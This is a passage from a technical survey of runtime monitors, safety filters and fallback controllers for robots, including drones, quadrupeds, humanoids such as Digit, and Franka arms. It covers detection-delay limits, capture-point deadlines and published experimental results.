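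| Prediction time | Backup interventions | Safety violations | Largest distance from path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

A longer prediction makes the backup take over earlier, which leaves room for wheel slip and slow motors. In simulation, 0.5 seconds seemed to be enough, but on the physical robot violations stopped entirely only at 0.75 seconds. That figure comes from trials, not from the proof, so it may be too short for a different fault or a slippery pavement. Jäger and colleagues suggest including wheel slip, motor delay and acceleration limits in the recovery calculation.

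They also let a neural network, trained on human driving, steer the robot along an urban test track with a prediction time of 0.6 seconds. Over three runs, excluding the start and end of the track, the backup took control three times and the robot stayed within 0.42 m of its path. The test was small, and the policy rarely needed help. The monitor took an average of 0.028 milliseconds per decision and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, within the 50 milliseconds available.

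### Keeping a backup available when perception fails

A filter can also fail because its state estimate is wrong. If a camera network reports that a wall is 2 m away when it is 0.5 m away, even a perfect braking model gives the wrong answer. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) addresses this with a backup that does not use the camera network.

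They define a *recovery set* X_R, in which a recovery policy π_R can keep the robot safe using only the sensors that still work:

f(x, π_R(g(x)), w) ∈ X_R for every x in X_R and every w in W

Here g(x) is the reading from those sensors and w is a disturbance, such as wind, within a known range W. A drone that has landed in a field is in a recovery set, because it stays safe with its rotors off and without a camera.

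The drone must also be able to reach the field. *Model predictive control* (MPC) plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first one and then plans again. Fallback-Safe MPC makes two plans at every step. One pursues the task using the camera, and the other reaches the recovery set without it. Both plans must begin with the same action. If the monitor then detects a perception failure, the robot carries out the rest of the backup plan. The backup plan must work for every disturbance and ordinary perception error within the stated bounds.

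In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road without landing on it. Fallback-Safe MPC slowed the drone down and kept a landing place on the near side within reach until it had found a plan to land on the far side, then flew the drone across. A comparison controller planned its landing only after the vision system had failed, and the drone came down on the road. Sinha and colleagues gave the drone a perfect monitor, so these simulations tested the planning but not the detection.

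A second simulation, of an aircraft taxiing along a runway, included a real detector. The network that estimated the aircraft's position had learned from 40,000 images of clear mornings, and failed in heavy weather. The monitor used the reconstruction error of the camera image, and the backup braked the aircraft to a stop. Sinha and colleagues calibrated the alarm on 100 runs that included perception failures. That let them bound missed detections. The probability that the aircraft stays safe is at least

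1 − δ − 1/(n + 1) − TV

where δ is the chosen risk and n is the number of calibration runs with a perception failure. TV is the *total variation distance*, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much the failures in deployment differ from those in calibration. With δ = 5%, n = 49 and identical kinds of failure, the bound is 93%. If TV is 0.5, it drops to 43%, and for a completely new kind of failure it guarantees nothing.

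The 900 test runs had the same mix of weather as the calibration runs. With the total risk set at 10%, no aircraft left the runway, and more than 80% of the runs that the backup stopped would otherwise have ended in failure. False alarms were close to zero even at a risk of 5%. The proof covers perception errors of any size once the alarm has fired, but it assumes that disturbances to the motion stay within W. A runway slippery enough to push them outside W would cause the same problem as the wet floor in the braking example.

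### Safety filters inside a learned world model

Some failures are easy to see but hard to express as a distance or a speed. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) wanted a robot arm to lift an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. No practical equation describes how the sweets move inside a soft bag, so they trained a *world model* on recordings. An encoder compresses the camera images into a latent state z, and a second network predicts the next latent state after each action. A classifier ℓ(z), trained on labelled images, is negative when sweets have spilled.

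A *latent safety filter* runs Hamilton-Jacobi reachability inside this model:

V(z) = min { ℓ(z), maxₐ E[V(z′)] }

where z′ is the predicted next state and E is the average over possible predictions. Reinforcement learning finds an approximate V without further trials on the robot. In a simulated task with blocks, the classifier recognised a failure only when two blocks had fallen, at step 28, while V was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

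In another simulation, a car started from 250 states from which it could avoid an obstacle. The image-based filter succeeded in 240 of them, and a similar filter with access to the true state succeeded in 246. The physical test used a Franka robot arm and a world model trained on 1,300 recordings, 150 of which showed spills. Nakamura and colleagues trained a deliberately unsafe policy on demonstrations in which people lifted the bag by its closed end while the opening was sealed. This policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills involved a single sweet. A good policy spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter.

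They also replayed a known unsafe motion under changed conditions. The filter still prevented spills with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer and whose contents have different weights. With one of these, the filter started to intervene before the spill but could not stop it. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder represented the M&M's and Skittles bags as similar, while the prediction network had learned only how a Skittles bag moves. If so, the braking problem can also occur when a learned model replaces the equation.

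*Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) describes a filter that uses this method to keep a walking robot, the Unitree G1 humanoid, away from obstacles. The filter runs on an external graphics card and sends commands to the robot's locomotion controller, so balance still depends on that controller.

### Treating uncertainty as a hazard

A world model can wrongly predict that an unsafe action will end safely when its training data lack the hazard. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained a world model on images of a simulated car that never entered one unsafe area. When they used the model to predict what would happen if the car drove into that area, the predicted car jumped to a safe place. A filter that relied on this prediction would have let the car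 continue.

A novelty detector applied to the predicted state could miss the error, because the predicted state looks ordinary. Their filter, UNISafe, instead measures how uncertain the step from one state to the next is. Several networks predict the next latent state, and the score u is the entropy of their combined prediction minus the average entropy of the individual ones. The subtraction removes the noise and leaves the epistemic part. UNISafe then counts high uncertainty as a failure:

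ℓ̃(z, u) = min { ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where κ is a positive scaling factor and ε is a conformal threshold from held-out runs. The new margin is negative if the classifier recognises a failure or if u exceeds ε. Because reachability looks ahead, the filter also avoids states from which the robot could no longer escape an uncertain prediction. An ordinary novelty alarm has no such backup and can only report the problem.

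In one test with the simulated car, the training data contained no failures. UNISafe's balanced accuracy in separating safe from unsafe states was 0.94, against 0.77 for a density estimate on the latent state alone. Raising the threshold by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states that the filter recognised from 95% to 43%. The test was favourable to the filter because the training runs had avoided exactly the unsafe region, so unfamiliar states and unsafe states were largely the same.

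A harder simulated task required an arm to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Seo and colleagues ran each filter from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Share of actions filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent filter without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Latent filter trained only on successes | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
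| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with noise included in the uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate, but a fifth of runs still failed, and the filter intervened about five times as often as the version without uncertainty. Including noise in the score prevented a few more failures but left over a quarter of runs unfinished, its main drawback. Examples of known failures helped even though the filter was designed to avoid unknown ones. When it was trained only on successes, it had to treat every failure as unfamiliar, and 28% of runs still failed.

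In a hardware test, a Franka arm pulled a block from a Jenga tower and placed it on top. The world model learned from 720 recordings, including 90 failures. Seo and colleagues then replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled the tower. Fewer of them ended in failure with UNISafe than with the latent filter that ignored uncertainty. People had already produced these failures, so the result is weaker evidence of how UNISafe handles completely new kinds of hazards.

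UNISafe also assumes that the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and that no unknown disturbance appears during operation. The wet floor violates that assumption. If the floor looks dry, the networks can all wrongly predict normal braking, as the ensemble did on ice. This shared error keeps u low and V too high. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction can be wrong even when the filter classifies it as familiar, and recommend a separate monitor for the whole system.

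Making the filter more cautious everywhere would reduce this risk but block more safe actions. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) reports that the number of safe actions a filter refuses depends on how the world model represents the scene, and compares three ways of adding safety labels to it. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a filter that adjusts its caution while the robot is running. The filter compares each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next observation, uses recent errors to set a range of possible states, and acts on the lowest V in that range. After a slip on the wet floor, such a filter could start braking earlier at the next wall, but at the first wall it would have no error to use until the robot was already braking.

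## What the fallback controller does after it takes over

The switching rules above rely on a fallback that still works in the conditions that triggered the alarm. Some fallbacks need very little, but others need a working camera, a good map or a human operator, any of which may be what has failed. The table sorts common fallbacks by what they depend on.

| Fallback | What must still work | How it can do harm |
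|---|---|---|
| Cut the power | A switch, plus brakes or a stable posture | A balancing robot falls |
| Controlled stop | Motors, joint sensors, balance, grip | The robot slides or stops too late |
| Kneel or lie down | The same, plus clear and level floor | The robot tips over on a staircase |
| Learned recovery policy | Sensors, and conditions the recovery policy can handle | It fails for the same reason as the main policy |
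| Return to a familiar state and retry | A clear way back, and a task that can restart | The robot repeats the failure |
| Plan a path to a safe place | Position, map, motion model, a correct idea of what is safe | The robot moves when it should have stayed put |
| Ask a person | A connection, time, and a safe way to wait | The answer comes too late |

An unforeseen fault is less likely to disable the fallbacks near the top, but they suit fewer robots and leave more of the task undone.

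### Cutting the power and kneeling

An industrial arm bolted to the floor usually has brakes that clamp its joints when the power goes off, so it holds its position whatever went wrong in its software. This can still be dangerous, since the arm can hold a trapped person against a table. A humanoid stays upright only by constantly adjusting its motors, so without power it falls. If a rigid, uniform body 1.7 m tall topples from standing, its top hits the floor at √(3gL) = √(3 × 9.81 × 1.7) ≈ 7.1 m/s, or about 25 km/h.

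Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how emergency stopping changed on the company's humanoid, Digit. The third generation had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but this meant Digit would fall if communication with the controller failed. Later robots carry the safety controller on board and can make a category 1 stop. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* explains that this kind of stop keeps the motors powered while the machine slows down, then cuts the power. The robot still needs working motors and balance while it slows down, and Agility has kept its deployed robots behind physical barriers.

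Agility Robotics' *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* (2026) announced a successor, Digit 5, in September. It is meant to work near people without barriers. The company says the robot monitors for people and responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position" (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*). In a promotional video, it drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. A kneeling robot has less far to fall and, if the posture is stable, no longer needs its motors to stay up.

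A promotional video can't show how often the robot fails to notice someone. The trigger, a person walking up, is also an event that the designers foresaw, and it doesn't indicate whether the robot's policy is still competent. Agility Robotics treats detecting conditions "not anticipated during development" as a separate aim.

### A second policy that keeps the robot moving

A robot that knelt at every close call would get little done. *Agile But Safe* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead gives a Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, two learned policies. The agile policy runs towards a goal at up to 3.1 m/s and tries to avoid obstacles on the way. The recovery policy only has to match a commanded forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate as quickly as it can. Earlier systems had paired a task policy with a backup and a learned estimate of danger, but *Agile But Safe* also uses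 the estimate to steer the backup.

That estimate is a value network trained on 200,000 simulated runs of the agile policy. It approximates

V(s) = max { c(s), min { g(s), V(s′) } }

where c is positive in a collision, g is zero or negative at the goal, and s′ is the next state under the agile policy. V is positive if the agile policy will hit something or never arrive. (The sign is the reverse of the one used for safety filters above, where a negative V meant failure.)

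When V reaches −0.05, the recovery policy takes over. The system searches, in at most five steps, for the velocity that brings the robot closest to its goal while keeping V below −0.05. The recovery policy then tries to reach that velocity, and may put the robot's knees on the ground to brake harder.

V predicts only that the agile policy will fail, whereas a Simplex monitor checks that the recovery policy will succeed. Suppose the robot is running at 3 m/s and an obstacle appears 30 cm ahead. The search may correctly return "stand still", but stopping in that distance requires a deceleration of 15 m/s², and even the highest-friction training floor, with a coefficient of 1.1, allows only about 10.8 m/s². He and colleagues assume that the robot can reach the commanded velocity quickly, and acknowledge that an object moving faster than the robot can under the recovery policy may still hit it.

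The system was tested in simulation with eight obstacles packed more tightly than in most of the training. One comparison policy was trained under a limit on collisions but had no recovery policy. The figures are averages over three training runs, each tested on 10,000 episodes.

| | Agile policy alone | With recovery policy | Collision limit in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 77.3% | 79.1% | 77.4% |
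| Collided | 21.7% | 5.7% | 9.1% |
| Ran out of time | 1.0% | 15.2% | 13.5% |
| Average speed when successful | 2.39 m/s | 2.08 m/s | 1.41 m/s |

The recovery policy prevented about three quarters of the collisions, but the success rate hardly rose. In effect, most runs that would have ended in a collision timed out instead. That is a good trade if the robot would have hit a person, but not if it would have hit a cardboard box and the delivery is urgent.

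On the physical robot, the full system succeeded in at least nine of ten runs at each of three sites. In a dim corridor, it collided once because the vision network missed an object. The value network uses the same vision output, so it could not have triggered the recovery policy for an obstacle missing from that output.

### Knowing the way out

The velocity search works only if V falls steadily as the command gets safer. Ahmed and Begum (2026) found in *TAIL-Safe* that many good detectors lack this property. Their experiments used a robot arm that picked up sweets and put objects in a bowl.

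Their system scores each proposed action a in state s. The score combines whether the object is in view, whether it looks familiar and whether the gripper is well placed to grasp it. A network Q(s, a) estimates the lowest score that the rest of the run will reach. If Q is negative, the system changes the action in small steps of length η in the direction that raises Q fastest:

a ← a + η ∇Q / ‖∇Q‖

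It stops when Q is no longer negative, or gives up after ten steps and halts.

Ahmed and Begum compared this monitor with three others on 480 recorded runs of the sweet-picking task. One measured disagreement between five policies trained with different random seeds. Another was a learned barrier, a network trained to classify each step as safe or unsafe. The third used only TAIL-Safe's score for the current step, without estimating the rest of the run or correcting actions.

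| Monitor | AUROC for unsafe steps | Corrected actions judged safe |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between five policies | 0.525 | 0% |
| Learned barrier | 0.987 | 6.9% |
| Current score only | 0.999 | not applicable |
| TAIL-Safe | 0.999 | 100% |

The five policies tended to output the same wrong action, and steering towards their average action made things worse. The current score did as well as Q on unsafe steps but was much worse at identifying steps that looked fine in runs that later failed.

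The barrier detected danger almost perfectly but could rarely correct an action, because its output was nearly flat across the unsafe region, where 97.4% of its gradients were close to zero. Suppose a gripper should close directly above a cup, and the barrier scores actions from −1 (certainly unsafe) to 1. An action that misses by 6 cm and one that misses by 5 cm might both score −0.99. Both scores are right, but they don't show that the second action is better.

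TAIL-Safe avoids this by giving Q a slope during training. For an action a* from a successful run, the training penalises Q wherever it rises above

1 − α ‖a − a*‖

With α = 0.2 per centimetre, this ceiling is −0.2 for a 6 cm miss and 0 for a 5 cm miss, so the score now favours moving towards the cup. In a separate test from 200 unsafe starting states, adding the slope raised the recovery rate from 35% to 100%.

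The recovery figures in the table need some caution because they come from scoring the corrected actions with a reference Q-function on recorded data, not from running them on a robot. This may favour TAIL-Safe, which improves its actions by increasing the value of a similar function. The flatness of the barrier was measured directly, though, and is enough to show that detecting danger and finding a recovery action are separate abilities.

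TAIL-Safe also ran on a physical arm, with 50 runs per task and condition. Success rose from 20–25% to 100% on both tasks. The baseline is approximate at best, since the 25.0% reported for one task would be 12.5 runs out of 50. The tests moved objects by up to 5 cm and turned them by up to 30°, the same ranges that Ahmed and Begum had used to generate failures for training. They report that Q becomes unreliable beyond those ranges, so the 100% success rate is weak evidence of how the controller would handle larger disturbances or other kinds.

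### Going back and trying again

A robot can sometimes recover without a map of dangerous states by returning to a state from which its policy has worked before. Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues (2025) built such a fallback in *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies*. Their monitor compares each camera image with images from normal runs and raises an alarm if even the closest match is too different. The arm then pauses for four or five seconds. If the anomaly persists, the arm moves a couple of centimetres in a random direction. If that also fails, it returns to a starting position similar to those of earlier successful runs.

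The random move can also clear a false alarm by giving the monitor a slightly different input. None of the steps requires knowing what caused the anomaly.

In the first test, an arm reached for a door handle while people covered the camera's view, blocked the handle or started the arm off course. The arm succeeded in none of 20 runs without the fallback and in 15 of 20 with it. In the second, a general-purpose policy had to put a toy apple in a bowl. It succeeded in 14 of 25 runs when nobody interfered. When people covered, removed, shook or overturned the bowl, it succeeded in 12 of 25 runs without the fallback and 15 of 25 with it, a difference that could easily be chance.

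| Step | Door handle: attempts | Door handle: successes | Apple: attempts | Apple: successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 48 | 3 | 37 | 3 |
| Small random move | 45 | 3 | 31 | 2 |
| Return to a known start | 42 | 9 | 29 | 7 |

Returning to a known start was always the fallback controller's last step, which may explain why it looks like the best one. In the apple task, people removed the disturbance after 5 to 8 seconds, so it may have been gone by the time the arm reset. A longer pause might have worked as well. Santhanam and colleagues recommend studying each step separately.

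Most of the remaining failures in the door task were handle collisions that the monitor missed. The monitor also wrongly flagged motion blur as an anomaly, which partly explains the 48 pauses in 20 runs. Retrying works only if the robot can return to the situation it started in, which is possible after it misses a handle but not after it knocks over a glass of water.

### Choosing a safe place before the alarm

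A drone over a street can't pause for long, and its starting point may be out of reach, so it needs somewhere else safe to go. The designers of Sinha and colleagues' fallback-safe planner specified the recovery sets in advance. FORTRESS, which Ganai, Sinha and colleagues presented in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025), instead finds safe places during the flight, using large models that handle images and text.

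These models are slow. The video model in the Sentinel tests took an average of 14 seconds per query, during which a drone flying at 5 m/s would travel 70 m. FORTRESS therefore uses the models at intervals during normal operation to anticipate what could fail and identify goals that would be safe in that event, such as an empty roof. When a monitor raises the alarm, a fast planner computes a path that the drone can physically fly to one of these goals, avoiding areas that are dangerous because of what is in them, such as a crowd.

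Ganai and colleagues found that this method classified safe and unsafe situations more accurately than querying a slow reasoning model after the alarm, both on synthetic tests and on data from a four-legged robot. It also improved safety and planning success in simulation and on a physical drone. Designers no longer have to list every safe place by hand, but the drone now depends on the models to identify safe places correctly. A goal can also go out of date, for example if people walk onto a lawn that was empty at the last query.

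Asking a person for help also causes delay. A person may understand a strange situation better than any program, but a trotting robot has to reach a safe state before it can wait for a reply, so human help can only supplement another fallback.

### A fallback that made an accident worse

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then began to pull over, its fallback after certain crashes, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m).

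Cruise's recall report to the US road safety regulator, filed in November 2023, attributes this to the software misclassifying the crash as a side impact, which made the car try to clear the lane when it should have stayed where it was. The engineering firm Exponent gave the same explanation in a technical analysis published in January 2024 as part of a report by Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software's response.

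Pulling over is often sensible, because another vehicle may hit a car that has stopped in traffic. Let p be the probability that a person is under the car, H the extra harm of moving if so, and h the extra harm of staying if not. Moving is the better choice only if

p · H < (1 − p) · h

If H is 1,000 times h, the car should move only when p is below about 0.1%. But the estimate of p comes from the same perception system that may have just misread the crash. A simpler rule, such as staying still after any contact the car cannot positively identify, does not require estimating p.

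Digit 5 also chooses among several responses. Agility's chief technology officer, quoted by Tangermann, said the choice depends on "exactly what sort of human presence is detected". A mistake in identifying that presence could make the robot step aside when it should have stopped.

### Handing control back

If a monitor uses the same threshold for taking over and handing back, control can switch rapidly. With a threshold of 0.80 and successive scores of 0.79, 0.81, 0.78 and 0.82, control switches at every step, up to 50 times a second, and neither controller completes a movement. The usual remedy is *hysteresis*, which means using two thresholds. The fallback might take over above 0.80 and hand back only below 0.60, perhaps after the score has stayed there for half a second. Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot applied the same idea to positions by letting its main controller resume only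 inside a smaller set of states around the path.

Agile But Safe uses the same threshold of −0.05 for switching to the recovery policy and for switching back to the agile policy. It instead smooths the handover by rewarding the recovery policy for keeping the legs near a low standing pose from which the agile policy can easily continue.

Hysteresis does not help when the score is low only because the robot has stopped. If the illustrative four-legged robot slips on ice and its fallback lowers it to the ground, the dynamics residual soon drops to zero. The monitor hands back control, the robot stands up and trots, and it slips again. To break this cycle, the system has to keep a record of the alarm. The robot could resume with one slow step and, after a second slip, stay down until someone has checked the floor. Santhanam and colleagues use a cruder limit, counting recovery actions towards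 the maximum length of the run so that the arm cannot retry forever.

Handing control back to the policy can also put it in unfamiliar conditions. An adaptation module relies on the robot's recent motion, which just after a handover includes the fallback's movements. These may be unlike anything in the module's training data. He and colleagues give this as one reason such a module would be hard to add to their system. Developers could reduce the problem by including handovers in training, so that the policy learns to start from the postures and motion histories the fallback leaves.

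## Detection delay and the time left before recovery is impossible

Even a fallback controller that works perfectly is useless if it starts too late. Four delays separate the start of an abnormal condition from the fallback's first effect on the robot's motion, and together they must be shorter than the time the robot takes to leave the recoverable set:

t_detect + t_decide + t_switch + t_respond < t_exit

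Detection ends with the alarm, but the system must then choose a fallback and switch to it, and the motors need a moment to build up force. The deadline for recovery, t_exit, comes before the visible fall or collision, often long before.

The robot that trotted onto ice raised its alarm after 0.35 seconds and would have hit the ground at 0.9 seconds. If the decision takes 0.02 seconds, the switch 0.02 and the motor response 0.06, the fallback takes effect at 0.45 seconds. If the robot left the recoverable set at 0.40 seconds, it still falls, even though the alarm came 0.55 seconds before impact. This delay does not include the 0.4 seconds the robot needs to fold its legs, because the recoverable set contains only states from which the whole manoeuvre succeeds.

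Developers can remove nearly all of the decision time by preparing fallback options before any alarm, as FORTRESS does when it picks landing places. Detection time is harder to reduce because a monitor needs time to gather evidence.

### A deadline for a standing robot

For a two-legged robot, a simple model gives the deadline as a formula. The *linear inverted pendulum* treats the robot as a single mass that moves at a constant height h above the ground. Let x be the horizontal position of the centre of mass and p the *centre of pressure*, the point under the feet where the ground's push effectively acts. The mass accelerates away from that point:

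acceleration = ω² (x − p), with ω = √(g/h)

The *capture point* is the place where the robot would have to step to come to rest. It depends on both position and speed v:

ξ = x + v/ω

*Dynamic Walking* (2020) credits the idea to Pratt and Hof, who arrived at it independently. Combining the two equations shows how the capture point moves:

dξ/dt = ω (ξ − p)

*Predictive Whole-Body Control of Humanoid Robot Locomotion* (2020) models the robot as an inverted pendulum and identifies the divergent component of motion as the unstable part of the pendulum's motion. The further this component is from the centre of pressure, the faster it moves away.

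A robot can stop without taking a step if its footprint covers the capture point, as *Quadruped Capturability and Push Recovery via a Switched-Systems Characterization of Dynamic Balance* (2022) explains. The robot shifts its centre of pressure towards the toes, beyond the capture point, which moves the capture point back. Once the capture point has passed the toes, the robot can no longer do this, and a fallback that keeps the feet in place cannot recover.

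Suppose the centre of mass is 0.9 m high and a faulty policy keeps the centre of pressure stuck under the ankle. Then ω is 3.30 per second, and the capture point's distance from the ankle grows by a factor of 2.72 every 1/ω, or 0.30 seconds. If a light push puts it 2 cm in front of the ankle and the foot ends at 10 cm, the deadline is

t_exit = (1/ω) ln(10/2) ≈ 0.49 s

At that moment the robot hardly looks as if it is falling. If its mass started directly above the ankle, the mass has moved less than 5 cm and the body leans about 3°. A rigid pendulum of the same height would take about another second to reach the ground, so an alarm one second before impact would come just too late for this fallback.

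A stronger push that puts the capture point at 4 cm shortens the deadline to 0.28 seconds. After the weaker push, a fallback that can step has more time. If the foot can land 50 cm ahead and the step takes 0.3 seconds, the robot has to start the step within about 0.67 seconds. *Capturability-based Analysis of Legged Robot with Consideration of Swing Legs* (2016) likewise concludes that longer steps and stronger motors improve a robot's ability to come to a stop. The pendulum model leaves out arm swing and changes in height, which can help a real robot recover, so 0.49 seconds is a rough guide, not a limit for any particular robot.

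### The shortest possible detection delay

No monitor can combine instant alarms with very rare false ones. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, studied how quickly a detector can react when the distribution of its readings changes. His theory gives this lower limit on the average delay, in samples:

delay ≥ ln(γ) / D

Here γ is the average number of samples between false alarms. D is the information per sample, or *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which measures how strongly an average reading taken after the change favours "changed" over "normal". *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the limit to language models, explains that each reading supplies D units of evidence on average, and the detector has to collect ln(γ) units before it raises an alarm.

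If the readings have Gaussian noise and a fault shifts their mean by k standard deviations, D is k²/2. A monitor that runs 50 times a second takes 4.32 million samples a day, and the natural logarithm of that number is 15.3. With one false alarm a day, detecting a shift of one standard deviation therefore takes at least 15.3/0.5, or about 31 samples. The table gives the limit in seconds for other cases.

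| Shift in the average reading | One false alarm a day | One an hour | One a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a standard deviation | 2.44 s | 1.94 s | 1.28 s |
| One standard deviation | 0.61 s | 0.48 s | 0.32 s |
| Two standard deviations | 0.15 s | 0.12 s | 0.08 s |

A delay of 0.61 seconds is too long for the standing robot, whose deadline was 0.49 seconds. Accepting a false alarm every minute instead of every day only about halves the delay, even though it allows 1,440 times as many false alarms. Doubling the shift relative to the noise cuts the delay to a quarter. A better sensor or a more accurate dynamics model therefore shortens the delay far more than a looser threshold does. Simulations in *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) also show that the delay depends only weakly on how often false alarms are allowed. For a shift of one standard deviation, making a false alarm 100 times less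 likely increased the average delay only from 18.6 to 27.6 samples.

The limit assumes that the readings are independent, both before and after the change. Residuals taken 20 milliseconds apart are often correlated, because a foot that slips in one reading is usually still slipping in the next. In the simplest model, a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring readings cuts the information per sample to a third, which raises the limit for a shift of one standard deviation from 0.61 to 1.8 seconds. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, describes how Lai extended the limit to dependent readings in 1998.

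The cumulative sum reaches Lorden's limit when false alarms are rare, but only if its designer knows exactly how the fault changes the readings. Nobody knows this for an unanticipated fault, so a real monitor will usually be slower. The formula for the limit is an approximation that becomes exact only as false alarms become very rare. It limits the average delay, so some individual alarms come sooner. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) derives a related limit for runs of fixed length, in which the delay grows with the logarithm of the run length.

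A fall becomes easier to detect as it progresses because the capture point moves further away with every sample, whereas the table assumes a constant shift. If the robot can measure the capture point's position with a noise standard deviation of 2 cm, the shift grows from one standard deviation to five by the deadline. By the same evidence calculation, a monitor designed for this pattern would need about 13 samples, or 0.26 seconds, to detect the fall at a rate of one false alarm a day. That leaves 0.23 seconds for the decision, the controller switch and the motor response.

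### Sudden, slow and intermittent faults

The time a monitor has also depends on how the fault develops. Research on falling robots distinguishes three kinds of fault. An *abrupt* fault happens suddenly, as when a robot steps into a hole. An *incipient* fault grows slowly, as when a joint follows its commands less and less accurately. An *intermittent* fault comes and goes, as when a robot keeps brushing against obstacles.

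Mungai and Grizzle (2023), in *Optimizing Lead Time in Fall Detection for a Planar Bipedal Robot*, compared abrupt and slowly growing faults on a simulated robot that had to stay standing. The abrupt faults were pushes of up to 320 N lasting 0.075 seconds, and the slow faults were pushes of up to 46 N lasting one second. Half of each kind ended in a fall. A classifier trained on safe and falling runs gave an average lead time of 0.48 seconds for abrupt faults and 0.97 seconds for slow ones, with no false alarms or misses.

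Slow faults leave more time for recovery, but they are hard to detect early. At first the readings look almost normal, and the robot's controller masks the fault by compensating for it, so much of the extra time can pass before a monitor detects it. Any threshold low enough to catch the first signs will also trigger on harmless sway.

Mungai and Grizzle also tested a detector that set its threshold from safe runs alone, which matters for faults that nobody has recorded. It was almost as fast as the classifier when they trained and tested it on each of the two kinds of fault separately, with lead times of 0.46 and 0.91 seconds. With both kinds mixed, its average lead time was 0.50 seconds, compared with 0.65 seconds for the classifier.

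Mungai, Prabhakaran and Grizzle (2023) included intermittent faults in their study of the humanoid Digit, *Fall Prediction for Bipedal Robots*. They trained a small neural network on single simulated pushes to the robot's back, then tested it on pairs of pushes two seconds apart. The first push was always harmless by itself, but the second could make the robot fall. The average lead time was 1.64 seconds, compared with 1.52 seconds for single pushes, and there were no false alarms. Some alarms may have followed the harmless first push, which would lengthen the average.

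Intermittent faults therefore do not always leave less time, but each episode may end before the monitor has collected enough evidence, with the robot still off balance when the next one starts. A monitor that discards its evidence between episodes has to start collecting it again each time. Abrupt faults leave the least time of the three, and a strong enough push can move the capture point beyond the toes before any monitor could react.

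### Tests on the Digit robot

The 2023 studies analysed recorded runs, but Prabhakaran, Grizzle and Mungai (2025), in *Standing Tall*, ran the Digit predictor live, so that an alarm triggered a recovery controller. The predictor uses the last ten readings, taken 40 times a second. One network predicts whether the robot will fall, and two others estimate how much time is left. Each decision took about 5 milliseconds, a negligible part of the time available.

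In simulation, the alarm came on average 0.42 seconds after the push and 1.17 seconds before the fall, again with no false alarms. The recovery controller then saved 97% of the runs that would otherwise have ended in a fall. This recovery rate is more informative than the lead time, because Prabhakaran and colleagues count a fall only once the centre of mass drops below 10% of its initial height. By then the robot is practically on the ground, so the 1.17 seconds include time when it could no longer recover. The recovery rate shows that nearly all the alarms came early enough for the robot to recover, at least for pushes to the same spot on the back as in training.

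The evidence from the physical robot is thinner. In 13 runs, people pushed Digit with a pole, and the predictor flagged seven of the pushes as leading to a fall. It estimated an average lead time of 1.04 seconds. But the recovery controller took over after every alarm, so nobody knows which alarms were false or how much time was actually left.

Prabhakaran and colleagues then simulated pushes from directions absent from the training data. The false positive rate rose from zero to 8%, and to 13% for pushes from the side. The estimates of the time left also became unreliable, with the largest error rising from 0.09 to 2.41 seconds. A system that used these estimates to choose between a slow fallback and a fast one could easily choose the wrong one.

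Further training on side pushes reduced false positives to 0.3% or less but delayed the average alarm from about 0.42 to 0.59 seconds after the push. The new average misses the pendulum's 0.49-second deadline, which the old one met. That deadline may not hold for Digit, and Prabhakaran and colleagues did not report a new recovery rate, so the effect of the slower alarm on recovery is unknown. They consider the remaining lead time of about 1.2 seconds ample because it is well above their 0.2-second minimum, but both are times until the fall, not until recovery becomes impossible.

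### Falling with less damage

Once recovery is impossible, a controller can still affect how the robot falls. *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu et al., 2025) describes a system for the Unitree G1 humanoid that waits until a fall seems unavoidable, then hands control to a policy trained to limit the damage.

The predictor was trained on 81,920 simulated walking runs with slips, trips, pushes, sensor noise, delays and altered physical properties. In each run that ended in a fall, the first two thirds were labelled "safe" and the last moments before impact "falling". The part in between, where it is unclear whether the robot could still recover, was left out. The length of the "falling" part controls how early the alarm comes.

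| Part of the run labelled as falling | False alarms, share of stable steps | Average time from alarm to impact |
|---|---|---|
| Last 0.1 s | 0.04% | 0.29 s |
| Last 0.2 s | 0.06% | 0.41 s |
| Last 0.4 s | 0.16% | 0.70 s |
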